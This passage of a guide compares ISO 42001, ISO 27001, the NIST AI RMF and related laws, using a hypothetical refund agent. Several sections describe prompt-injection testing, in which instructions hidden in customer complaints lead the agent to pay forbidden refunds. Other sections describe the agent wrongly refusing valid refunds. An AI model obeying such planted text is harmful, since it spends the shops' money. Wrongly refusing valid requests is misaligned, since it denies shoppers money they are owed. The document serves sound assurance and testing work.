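| Impact assessment (A.5) | 4 | An assessment of how the agent could affect shoppers and society |
| Life cycle (A.6) | 9 | Requirements, design records, tests, a deployment plan, monitoring and event logs |
| Data (A.7) | 5 | Records of where data came from, and standards for its quality |
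| Information for others (A.8) | 4 | Instructions for shops, a channel for reporting harm, and a plan for announcing incidents |
| Use (A.9) | 3 | Rules that keep the agent to its intended purpose |
| Suppliers and customers (A.10) | 3 | An agreed split of duties between the firm, the model provider and the shops |

ISO 27001 is about keeping information confidential, accurate and available. At the refund firm, that information includes customers' order histories, the access key for the model and the prompt text. The controls cover areas such as access rights, logging, backups, suppliers and secure development. If a planted instruction could make the agent reveal another customer's address, the firm has an information security risk and should treat it under ISO 27001.

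Suppose the agent misreads the shop's 30-day rule and refuses a valid refund. Nobody has stolen or corrupted any data, so this would be hard to classify as an information security failure. ISO 42001 covers it because a company must assess what its AI risks would mean for individuals and societies as well as for itself, whereas ISO 27001 doesn't specify whose losses to consider.

ISO 42001 doesn't replace ISO 27001. None of its 38 controls deals specifically with encryption or access rights, so the permissions on the refund agent's account would fall more naturally under ISO 27001. A company that already has an ISO 27001 certificate can reuse much of its work on risk assessment and internal audit for ISO 42001.

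The supplier controls are fairly easy to meet. The firm needs a process to ensure that its use of the provider's model fits its own approach to responsible AI, and it needs to decide who is responsible for what. It could meet them by testing the model thoroughly, or by reading the provider's documentation and signing a contract.

### An impact assessment and one line of a Statement of Applicability

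The AI system impact assessment is the biggest addition in ISO 42001. It must cover the consequences of deploying the system, of its intended use and of foreseeable misuse. The standard's guidance suggests considering areas such as fairness, safety and financial consequences, and the needs of groups such as children, elderly people and workers.

One entry for the refund agent might look like this:

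| Question | The refund firm's entry |
|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | The agent refuses refunds that the shop's policy allows. |
| Who would it affect? | Shoppers, especially those who don't write the shop's language well or who give up after one refusal. |
| How bad would it be? | The shopper loses the price of the order, usually $20 to $150. |
| How likely is it? | In a test on 500 valid requests, the agent refused 21 (4.2%). |
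| What is the firm doing about it? | Shoppers can ask for a person, and staff review 50 refusals a week. |
| What did managers decide? | The head of product accepts the remaining risk until the next review in March. |

A shop would most want to see the fourth row, and the firm could have filled it in much less informatively. The standard requires the "realistic likelihood" of a risk "where applicable", so another firm might just write "low", though a good auditor would ask how it had reached that rating.

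The matching line in the Statement of Applicability would be shorter:

| Control | Included? | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4, AI system verification and validation | Yes | The agent pays out shops' money, and the risk register includes wrong refunds and wrong refusals. The firm tests each new model version on 500 cases before release. |

The last sentence goes beyond what ISO 42001 requires, since the statement only has to name the control and justify it. ISO 27001 also requires the company to state whether each necessary control is in place.

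The firm could plausibly exclude the control on data preparation if it doesn't train models or prepare data for the agent. It would have a much harder time excluding the control on event logs, because it calls for logging at least whenever the system is in use.

A shop would learn more from a company's documented controls and impact assessments than from its certificate. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the company makes the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate" and can choose whether to share its impact assessments. The shop can ask for both, but the company has wide discretion to refuse.

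### The company decides what failure rate is acceptable

The firm's managers accepted a wrong-refusal rate of 4.2%. If the agent handles 10,000 valid requests a month, 420 shoppers don't get money they are owed. Could the firm still get its certificate?

ISO 42001 requires a company to set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The guidance lists "acceptable error rates" as a possible basis for a company's evaluation plan but gives no figures. If the refund firm set its limit at 5% and a competitor set its limit at 0.5%, both could very likely hold the same certificate.

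The firm could raise its limit after a bad result. If a system can't meet its documented criteria, the guidance advises the firm to reconsider the intended use and the performance requirements, or to manage the deficiencies. If a new model version wrongly refuses 8% of valid requests, for example, the firm could fix it, restrict it to small orders, or raise the limit to 10% and record who approved the change and why.

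The firm isn't completely free to set its own criteria. Its policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, such as laws and contracts, so a 5% limit would be hard to defend if the firm had promised its customers 1%. Its method of assessing risk must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", so it would be awkward to call an 8% failure rate "low" in one assessment and "high" in another. If the limit was 5%, the measured rate was 8% and the firm did nothing, the auditor should report it. But the auditor has very little basis for telling the firm that 5% is too high.

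ISO 42001 sets no maximum error rate because it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and no single limit would suit them all. A 5% error rate might be fine for a tool that suggests shoes but unacceptable for one that reads X-rays. A certificate could still state the company's chosen limit and its latest measured error rate. This would make it far more informative, and buyers wouldn't have to ask each company for those figures.

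### From Stage 1 to recertification

ISO certification runs in a three-year cycle, which *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) describes in some detail. Tamura and Sigman both work for the audit firm Schellman, so their timings reflect one certification body's experience, but the basic sequence is the same for ISO 27001.

Some companies pay for a practice review before the outside auditors arrive.

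Stage 1 usually takes a day or two. The auditors read the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the Statement of Applicability, and meet the people who run the management system. They check whether the system is well designed and the company is ready for the full audit. They report any areas of concern, which can become formal findings later if the company ignores them. Stage 2 typically follows 4 to 12 weeks later. If the gap exceeds six months, the company may have to repeat Stage 1.

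Stage 2 is about whether people do what the documents describe. Tamura gives a range of three to nine days or more, and Sigman one to three weeks. The auditors look at the whole management system and at all the Annex A controls in scope. For the refund agent, they might ask for:

- the risk register, the criteria for acceptable risk, and the name of whoever approved the remaining risks
- the latest impact assessment, and the one before it
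- test results and approvals for a few recent model versions
- event logs, and records of how staff monitor the agent
- proof that the people who write and review prompts are competent to do so
- the contract with the model provider, and the firm's own review of that provider
- the internal audit report, records of the managers' review, and the list of past failures with their causes

Auditors also interview the people responsible for controls, and may watch them work. Interviews are a good way to catch paperwork that nobody uses. An auditor might ask an engineer what she does when a new prompt fails a test, and then ask to see the record from the last time it happened. The auditor may also find that she has never heard of the impact assessment, which reading the document would not have shown.

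When the auditors find that the company hasn't met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. It is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. If the refund firm had forgotten to update the agent's impact assessment after one model change, that would probably be minor. If it had never done an assessment, that would be major. Before the certification body can issue a certificate, the firm has to correct any major nonconformity and the certification body has to verify the correction. For a minor one, a convincing plan to correct it is usually enough. Auditors may also note "opportunities for improvement", which the company doesn't have to act on.

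Customers can read a SOC 2 Type 2 report, but an ISO audit report goes to the audited company, and buyers normally see only a public certificate of a page or two. That certificate would look the same whether the company passed easily or with eight minor nonconformities.

After certification, auditors return once a year for a surveillance audit. According to Tamura, these audits take about a third as long as the initial audit and cover only a sample of the controls. Sigman adds that they focus on operation, evaluation and improvement (clauses 8 to 10). A full recertification audit then starts the next cycle.

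If the refund firm's initial audit took nine days, each of the two surveillance audits would take about three days. That makes about 15 days of auditing in three years, during which the firm would change the agent about 1,200 times.

The auditors don't need to see every change, because they are trying to find out whether the firm handles changes well. But the firm could switch to a very different model the week after a surveillance audit, and the auditors might not look at how it handled the switch for almost a year. Certification bodies can hold special audits in between, and can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but somebody first has to tell them about a problem.

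### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

National bodies such as UKAS in the United Kingdom accredit the certifiers. Sigman explains that the national bodies review a certifier's methods and its staff's competence, watch it carry out a real audit, and repeat the process every year. He recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first with an ISO 42001 certificate before ISO had published the final draft of the standard, when no accredited body could have issued one.

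Certification bodies had no international standard written specifically for ISO 42001 audits until mid-2025, when ISO/IEC published *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), usually known as ISO/IEC 42006. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess certification bodies.

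Under the independence rules, a certification body can't advise its ISO 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also can't carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". It can't outsource the certification work to another company.

Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI, which may fall within those four years. Each also needs 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits. The team must collectively know all the Annex A controls, understand techniques such as machine learning, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

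One year of AI-related experience is not much. Someone with that background should be able to check that the refund firm ran its 500 test cases and that a manager approved the result. But it takes a specialist to judge whether those cases are hard enough to reveal how the agent handles planted instructions, and some teams may not include one. For a transition period of up to two years after 2025, certification bodies can also choose team leaders who have experience of three ISO 27001 audits instead of three ISO 42001 audits. This seems unavoidable for a new standard, but some early audits will have leaders whose experience is mostly in information security.

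ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the auditors can't do a proper audit without that material, they must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead until they get access.

The certificate must state which version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, so a shop that obtains a copy of the statement can check that it has the right version. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. The refund firm can tell shops that it has a certified AI management system, but it can't put an ISO 42001 badge on the agent. ISO/IEC allows a certificate to form part of a separate product certification scheme, which would need its own requirements for the product.

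### Which AI companies hold certificates, and for what

Several leading AI companies have announced one or both certificates, and the stated scopes vary a good deal.

| Company | Certificate announced | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | ISO 42001, November 2024 | Four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe |
| Anthropic | ISO 42001, January 2025 | The company's AI management system; it also lists ISO 27001 among its certificates |
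| Microsoft | ISO 42001, March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat |
| OpenAI | ISO 27001, September 2025 | Its programming interface and business versions of ChatGPT |

Companies add products to these certificates over time, so a buyer should ask for the current certificate rather than rely on an announcement. The buyer should also check which products, legal entity and sites it covers, and the company's stated role. For example, a company might be certified as a provider of AI services even though the auditors did not look at how it trains its models.

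Amazon Bedrock, for example, gives customers access to models from several developers. Amazon's certificate is about how Amazon manages the service, so it isn't evidence of how those developers trained and tested their models. If the refund firm reached its model through Bedrock, it would need to assess Amazon and the model's developer separately. Neither company's certificate would cover what the refund firm did with the model.

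### ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act

An ISO 42001 certificate does not show that a company complies with the EU AI Act, although some buyers assume it does. It also gives the company no legal presumption of compliance.

Under the Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption starts only once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the substance of each standard to see whether it accurately reflects the law.

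The standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The missing standards were one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

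As of October 2026, one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was ready. It covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

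The EU did not use the existing ISO 42001 as its standard for the AI Act. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an article by adamleonsmith on the draft of EN 18286, reports that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act's final text.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act lists what the quality management system of a provider of a high-risk AI system must contain. In a comparison, the British standards body BSI (2026) found nothing in ISO 42001 that matches the duties to have a strategy for complying with the Act, report serious incidents, and communicate with authorities. The Act also requires design, verification and validation for each AI system, whereas BSI describes the ISO 42001 requirements as "process-level", with controls that a company can select. BSI sells both standards and has an interest in companies buying both, but the ISO text supports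 its reading.

ISO 42001 is now also a European standard. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition, is numbered EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. "EN" means that the European standards bodies have adopted the text. Adoption alone doesn't bring the presumption of conformity, which requires the Commission to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

This probably makes little difference to the refund firm. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but doesn't appear to include refunds for online shopping, so Article 17 would not apply. If the firm sold a tool that ranks job applicants, it would have good reason to follow EN 18286 before December 2027. BSI recommends the standard for any company that puts high-risk AI systems on the EU market.

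Even then, the presumption would cover only the quality management system. The Act has separate requirements for the AI system itself, including accuracy and robustness, and the harmonised standards for those are still in development. A company could therefore be legally presumed to manage quality properly but still have to show by other means that its hiring tool is accurate enough.

Companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the refund firm's supplier, have no harmonised standard to follow. The Commission had not yet requested one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing. The Commission points these companies to its code of practice instead, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity either.

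## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: reporting without a certificate

A company can report on the NIST framework after consulting only its own employees, whereas an ISO certificate means that outside auditors have at least questioned the company's staff for a few days.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) has two parts, and companies usually report on the second, the Core, which contains the four functions.

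### Four functions and 72 subcategories

Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are short statements of outcomes the organisation should achieve. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) counts 72 subcategories.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What it involves for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, named owners, staff training, and rules for dealing with the model provider |
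| Map | 5 | 18 | What the agent is for, who could lose money through it, and what could go wrong |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Choosing metrics, testing the agent against the mapped risks, and tracking the results |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Deciding which risks to fix first, responding to failures, and watching the agent after launch |

Govern applies across the organisation, while a company can apply the other three functions to one system at one stage of its life. The refund firm could therefore write its Govern answers once, but would need separate Map, Measure and Manage answers for the agent and for its hiring tool.

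The functions depend on one another. If the firm identifies under Map the risk that a customer hides an instruction in a complaint, it tests under Measure how often the agent follows such instructions, and decides under Manage whether to fix the agent, restrict it or accept the risk. Several Measure subcategories refer back to the risks identified under Map, so a firm that never thinks of hidden instructions can complete the rest of the framework without testing for them.

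Four subcategories bear most directly on safety, security and monitoring after deployment. In paraphrase, they are:

| Subcategory | Outcome | What the refund firm has to decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.4 | The organisation monitors how the system and its components behave in production. | Which behaviours to watch, and what should trigger a response |
| Measure 2.6 | The organisation regularly evaluates safety risks, and shows that the system is safe, can fail safely and stays within the organisation's risk tolerance. | The risk tolerance, and what counts as showing it |
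| Measure 2.7 | The organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. | Which attacks to try, how many times, and how many successes are too many |
| Manage 4.1 | The organisation carries out a monitoring plan after deployment, covering user feedback, appeals, overrides, incidents and changes. | How quickly to act, and who can switch the agent off |

Measure 2.6 comes closest to a pass mark because it requires the remaining risk to be within a limit, but the organisation sets that limit, as it does under ISO 42001. Measure 2.7 has no limit. If the refund agent obeyed 40% of planted instructions and the firm documented this carefully, the firm would have achieved Measure 2.7's outcome as worded. It would still have to explain under Manage what it was doing about the 40%, and a reader would learn a lot from seeing both answers.

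### Current and target profiles

A profile is a selection of the framework's outcomes fitted to one sector, technology or organisation. NIST publishes some, and companies can write their own. A company can compare a current profile, which describes what it does now, with a target profile, which describes what it wants to do, and list the work needed to close the gaps.

For Measure 2.7, the refund firm's current profile might record that an engineer tries a dozen attacks by hand before each new model version. Its target profile might require 1,200 automated attacks before any change to the model, prompt or tools, with no more than 0.5% of them producing a forbidden refund. The firm would then need to build the test, pay for the runs, and decide who can block a release.

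The 0.5% in this example is a pass mark, which the framework doesn't set but a company can add. The company can just as easily write a target profile with no pass mark, such as one that calls for "mature adversarial testing practices" by the second quarter. NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so a buyer who receives one should look for numbers in the target column.

### How the framework becomes a report

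The simplest report is a self-assessment, often a spreadsheet with 72 rows in which staff record a status, the evidence and an owner for each subcategory. Companies like to add up the rows, but the total can be hard to interpret. Saxton's page, for example, compares the framework with a set of controls that Saxton wrote, and lists direct matches for 47 of the 72 subcategories and partial matches for the other 25. Saxton states that AI helped draft the comparison on 9 November 2026 and that he reviewed it the next day. Such a comparison is a reasonable way to find gaps in a set of controls, but a company that adopted all of Saxton's controls on paper could report the same totals without having tested anything.

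A self-assessment is more believable if each row links to a dated record, someone outside the product team filled it in, and some rows record failures. A sales team could use a first assessment with 72 green rows to match competitors' claims, but a careful buyer should probably trust it less than one with 15 red rows and a plan for each.

A shop can also send the refund firm a questionnaire. If it asks, "Do you follow the NIST AI RMF?", the firm can truthfully answer yes if it has read the framework and assigned someone to it, because there is no agreed minimum for following voluntary guidance. A more specific question is harder to answer emptily, such as "In your latest test, how many planted instructions did the agent obey, out of how many, and on which model version?" A refusal to answer would also be informative.

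A contract can make an answer binding. A clause requiring the firm to "align with" the framework would be difficult to enforce, because the two sides could disagree about whether 60 of the 72 subcategories are enough. A useful clause would name the framework's version, the subcategories that matter, the test, the limit its result must meet, and how soon the firm must tell the shop about a bad result.

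NIST wants requirements to pass along the supply chain in roughly this way in critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a planned profile that would help operators choose risk management practices and then communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers "in an actionable way". This approach may work better in critical infrastructure because a power company has far more bargaining power over its suppliers than a small online shop has over the refund firm.

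### What an outside assessor's letter can claim

No accredited certification exists for the AI RMF, but some companies pay an outside assessor to review their work against it and write a letter, which can contain useful facts. An assessor might write: "Between 2 and 13 November 2026 we compared the firm's records for its refund agent with version 1.0 of the AI RMF. We found evidence for 61 of the 72 subcategories. We list the other 11 below. We did not test the agent."

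The assessor could know everything stated in that letter. It could also report test results if it ran the tests or saw someone else run them. It could not truthfully write that NIST had approved the firm, that the firm held an accredited certificate, or that reviewing the records had shown the agent to be safe. Even the phrase "compliant with the NIST AI RMF" is doubtful, because it suggests the framework has requirements a company can fail.

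It also matters who writes the letter. A licensed accountant can examine a company's claims about its AI risk management under the same attestation standards that apply to SOC 2. The accountant would need specific criteria to judge against, so the company would first have to turn outcomes like "the organisation evaluates security" into statements such as "the company runs the attack set before every release". Alternatively, the company and the accountant can agree on particular checks, and the accountant reports what each check found without giving an opinion. A consultant may not be bound by the rules for either kind of work. The framework also doesn't stop a consultant from writing a company's policies and assessing them a few months later, which the certification rules for ISO 42001 forbid.

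California has begun to regulate assessors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. The other requires the state to create a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people can't carry out "covered" AI audits. The governor's office calls these the first US standards for independent third-party AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

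A covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A letter written to reassure a shop about a voluntary framework would probably fall outside that definition, so the registry may not help the shop judge the assessor. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards for AI audits are still in development and a separate Californian regime could add to fragmentation. This is a fair concern for companies that sell in many states, but buyers currently have no official list of AI assessors to consult.

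### One Measure entry, written in two ways

The refund firm could complete its entry for Measure 2.7 in either of these forms:

| Field | Process only | With a measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Customers may try to manipulate the agent. | An instruction hidden in a complaint makes the agent pay a refund that the shop's policy forbids. |
| Evaluation | The security team red-teams the agent before major releases. | The team placed 40 attack texts in 30 order histories each, making 1,200 runs on 9 November 2026. |
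| System tested | The refund agent | A fixed model version, prompt 212, all tools switched on, and the $200 cap active in code |
| Result | The head of security reviewed the findings. | The agent paid 18 forbidden refunds (1.5%). |
| Limit | Managers consider the risk acceptable. | No more than 0.5% |
| Action | The team will repeat the exercise before the next major release. | The firm blocked the release and will run the test again after changing the prompt. |
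| Not covered | (blank) | Instructions hidden in images, and attackers who adapt after a failed attempt |

Both entries could be honest, and both would fit the subcategory's wording. The first would still be true if the agent had paid all 1,200 forbidden refunds. A sales team might prefer to send the first, because the second reports a failure. But only the second gives the shop a figure it can compare with a competitor's or with the firm's next test.

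The test conditions matter as much as the rate. The 95% confidence interval around 1.5% would be about 0.9% to 2.4% if the 1,200 runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because the team reused 40 texts. If two of those texts caused all 18 bad refunds, the firm has found two weaknesses but learned little about how the agent would handle a new text.

A success rate per attempt can also understate the risk. If each attempt succeeds 1.5% of the time, a customer who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.985²⁰) of succeeding at least once. The shop should check whether anything stops a customer from trying 20 times. That control might be outside the model, such as a rule that sends repeated refund requests to a person.

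### The framework in late 2026

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The revision appears to be unfinished, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, so version 1.0, from January 2023, is still current. The revised framework would still have no pass mark, but the deletions could affect how companies report on topics such as bias. If a company refers to "the NIST framework" without a version number, readers in a year or two may take it to mean a different text.

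The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which NIST published in July 2024, is the framework's main companion document for products built on language models. It identifies risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and proposes actions under the four functions. The refund firm would find it more specific than the framework, for instance on attacks through prompts. Each organisation still chooses the actions that suit its goals and priorities.

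*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, or IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not the AI RMF, despite the similar name. The draft came out in December 2025 and covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The refund agent belongs mainly in the first. NIST called the text an "initial preliminary draft" and took comments until 30 January 2026, so a company can use it for ideas but shouldn't advertise conformity with it. The draft also mentions a separate NIST project to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, which may eventually give assessors more concrete things to check.

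The critical infrastructure profile is at an even earlier stage. NIST released Sheh and Stanley's concept note on 7 April 2026, and NIST's *Concept Note* page invites companies and researchers to join a group that will comment on the work. The note's examples are more demanding than most of the framework. They include agents with tested and verified guardrails, monitoring that detects when conditions move outside the range where a system is known to work, and systems with "verifiable performance guarantees". If the finished profile required such evidence, it would narrow the gap between the two entries in the table above. For now, these are examples of what good systems might include, and nobody can be assessed against them.

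NIST has also moved towards measuring models directly. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models' performance in selected areas. Grades for a base model could help the refund firm choose a supplier, but they would not show how the agent behaves with the firm's own prompt and tools.

### State laws that reward companies for following a framework

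Some US states have offered legal protection to companies that follow the framework. Texas has such a law in force. Colorado passed one in 2024 but has since replaced it, so older guides that list both states are out of date.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Only the state attorney general can sue under it, and a company normally has 60 days to correct a violation first. Penalties range from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for one that can't be cured, with additional daily fines if the violation continues.

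The act protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing, including adversarial testing
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk

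Only the last of these depends on a framework. A company that finds a violation by testing its system can use the defence even if it has never used the NIST framework. Following the framework perfectly is not enough if the company never finds the violation. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* correctly describes the condition as internal review plus a framework.

Other summaries are less precise. Best Lawyers, which publishes a directory of lawyers, says companies that substantially comply with the framework receive a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court assumes they were careful until someone proves otherwise. In the act itself, the presumption applies to anyone, whether or not they comply with the framework.

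The refund firm would rarely need the defence, because most of the act's prohibitions concern intent, such as deploying AI to encourage crime or discriminate unlawfully. An agent that refuses 4% of valid refunds inconveniences shoppers but probably doesn't violate this law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was broader, requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in high-risk systems. A deployer that ran a risk management programme, assessed impacts, reviewed its systems yearly and gave the required notices would be presumed to have taken that care. The act also offered a separate defence to companies that complied with a designated framework and took steps to discover and correct violations. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, explains that companies could discover violations through user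 feedback, adversarial testing or internal review.

Companies never got to use either protection. The act's start date moved from February to June 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. In May the governor signed a replacement. The attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce the original act in the meantime, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

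The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It contains no defence or presumption for following NIST or ISO, and provides that complying with the act is no defence to breaking other laws. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the act also drops the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the risk management programme, which were among the duties the earlier protection covered.

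The new Colorado act relies more on notices and records. It covers automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It would apply to the refund firm if the firm sold a tool for ranking job applicants, but it probably doesn't cover the firm's refund agent. Deployers must keep records that show their compliance, which may include version identifiers and change logs, for at least three years. People can ask for human review of an adverse decision where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must tell deployers about updates likely to affect a system's outputs, which would help with unannounced model changes.

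Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* contrasts the Texas incentive with requirements in two other states. California requires companies covered by its law to publish how they approach recognised standards, and Montana requires a risk management framework for AI in critical infrastructure. These state rules could change, since the Trump administration opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and Chambers considers the future of the Texas act uncertain.

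The best argument for these defences is that they make it safer for a company to look for its own failures. Without such a defence, an internal report that finds a violation mainly helps the attorney general build a case, and a cautious lawyer might advise against writing it. Referring to a recognised framework also gives smaller companies a fairly clear idea of what the state expects, and means legislators don't have to write technical rules that they would need to amend every year.

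The objection to such laws is that they reward paperwork. A company can produce policies, a risk register and 72 completed rows without making its system any safer, and because the framework has no pass marks, it is unclear what would count as failing to "substantially comply". Best Lawyers advises that the Texas defence works only if the company has documentation to support it. This is sound legal advice, but it also means companies are likely to spend money on documentation first.

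I give the objection less weight because compliance alone is not enough in Texas; a company also has to discover the violation. A bigger weakness may be that the Texas defence, read literally, requires discovery but not correction, whereas Colorado's abandoned version required both. After a consumer complaint, the Texas attorney general can also demand any metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, and the system's known limitations. A company with only the first kind of Measure entry would have little to hand over.

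Under a new Connecticut act on AI in employment, courts can treat proactive anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in discrimination cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Companies could still run easy tests to get this benefit, but a court would at least have a test to examine and could ask what the company did about the result.

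## Using one set of deployment records for several frameworks

Most of the records that help the refund firm under these state laws are also needed for its SOC 2 auditor and ISO certifier. If the firm gathered them separately for each framework, an engineer might have to prove four times that a colleague approved the same prompt. Firms avoid this by keeping one set of records and linking each record to every relevant framework.

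### The parts of a shared system

The firm starts with an inventory of the AI systems it runs, listing the model version, provider, tools, data and owner for each. A system missing from the inventory will probably be missing from the evidence for every framework.

The firm then writes a common control list, with each control stated once in the firm's own words. One entry might read, "No change to the agent's model, prompt or tools goes live until it passes the test set and a second person approves it." A crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's, links this entry to SOC 2's criterion on changes (CC8.1), ISO 27001's control on change management (A.8.32), ISO 42001's control on verification and validation (A.6.2.4) and the matching NIST outcomes.

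Each control needs an owner, preferably a named person. If the owner is "the engineering team", no one person is responsible for noticing when the control lapses.

Finally, the firm builds checks into its release process. The release software can reject any change that lacks a test result or an approval, and can save both at the time of release. Otherwise staff have to collect the evidence later, often by taking screenshots. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) puts collecting evidence by hand at more than 100 person-hours per audit cycle. A record saved at release is also more believable than one that staff put together the week before the auditor arrives.

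### What a match in a crosswalk means

Many crosswalks put two requirements side by side without showing how closely they match. NIST has a more exact method, which Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2023* (2024) explains. The person making the crosswalk first decides whether to compare the requirements' wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. They then record whether the first requirement is equal to the second, a subset of it, a superset of it, overlapping with it, or unrelated to it.

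Exact matches can be scarce. The Secure Controls Framework publishes a long list of common controls and maps many frameworks to it. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) AICPA 2017 Trust Services Criteria (TSC)* (2026) gives 37 matches for criterion A1.2, which concerns backups, recovery and protection from hazards such as fire. Thirty-six are overlaps, each with a strength of 5 out of 10, one is a subset, and none is equal to the criterion. The overlapping controls include emergency lighting and shielding against electromagnetic pulses, so a firm could have excellent evidence for several of them and still fall well short of the criterion.

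Two requirements that overlap with the same control also don't necessarily overlap with each other. For example, a SOC 2 criterion on testing changes before release and an ISO requirement on testing backups can both overlap with a common control on testing, but a record that satisfies one is useless for the other. Software that follows the links without checking their type could still show both requirements as met.

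The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law offers a broader comparison of ISO 42001, the NIST AI RMF and Singapore's AI Verify, organized by NIST's four functions. It shows what the frameworks have in common, but it is too general to establish whether a particular auditor will accept a particular test log.

### One model upgrade, from request to release

On 2 March, an engineer at the refund firm asks to move the agent from version 7 of the provider's model to version 8 because the provider will soon retire version 7. The request lists the head of product as the owner of the change. The security team reads the provider's notes on the new version and checks that the provider's SOC 2 report still covers the service. Staff then update the inventory, the risk register and the impact assessment.

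On 9 March, the release process runs 500 valid refund requests through the agent with the new model. The agent refuses 31 of them (6.2%). The firm's limit is 5%, so the process blocks the release. The engineer rewrites the prompt, and the agent refuses 17 requests (3.4%) in a second run. It also passes the firm's tests with planted instructions. A second engineer approves the change, the head of product accepts the remaining risk, and version 8 goes live on 20 March. The firm tells the shops about the upgrade and watches the agent more closely for two weeks.

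This work creates ten records. The table shows one reasonable way to link them to the frameworks. "A." marks a control in an ISO standard's Annex A.

| Record | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change request, with reason and owner | CC8.1 | A.8.32 | A.6.2.2 | Govern 2.1 |
| Updated inventory entry and configuration | CC6.1, CC8.1 | A.5.9, A.8.9 | A.4.2 | Govern 1.6 |
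| Review of the model provider | CC9.2 | A.5.22 | A.10.3 | Manage 3.1 |
| Revised risk register | CC3.2, CC3.4 | Clause 8.2 | Clause 8.2 | Manage 1.2 |
| Revised assessment of the impact on shoppers | No direct match | No direct match | Clause 8.4, A.5.4 | Map 5.1 |
| Results of both test runs | CC8.1 | A.8.29 (security tests only) | A.6.2.4 | Measure 2.5, Measure 2.7 |
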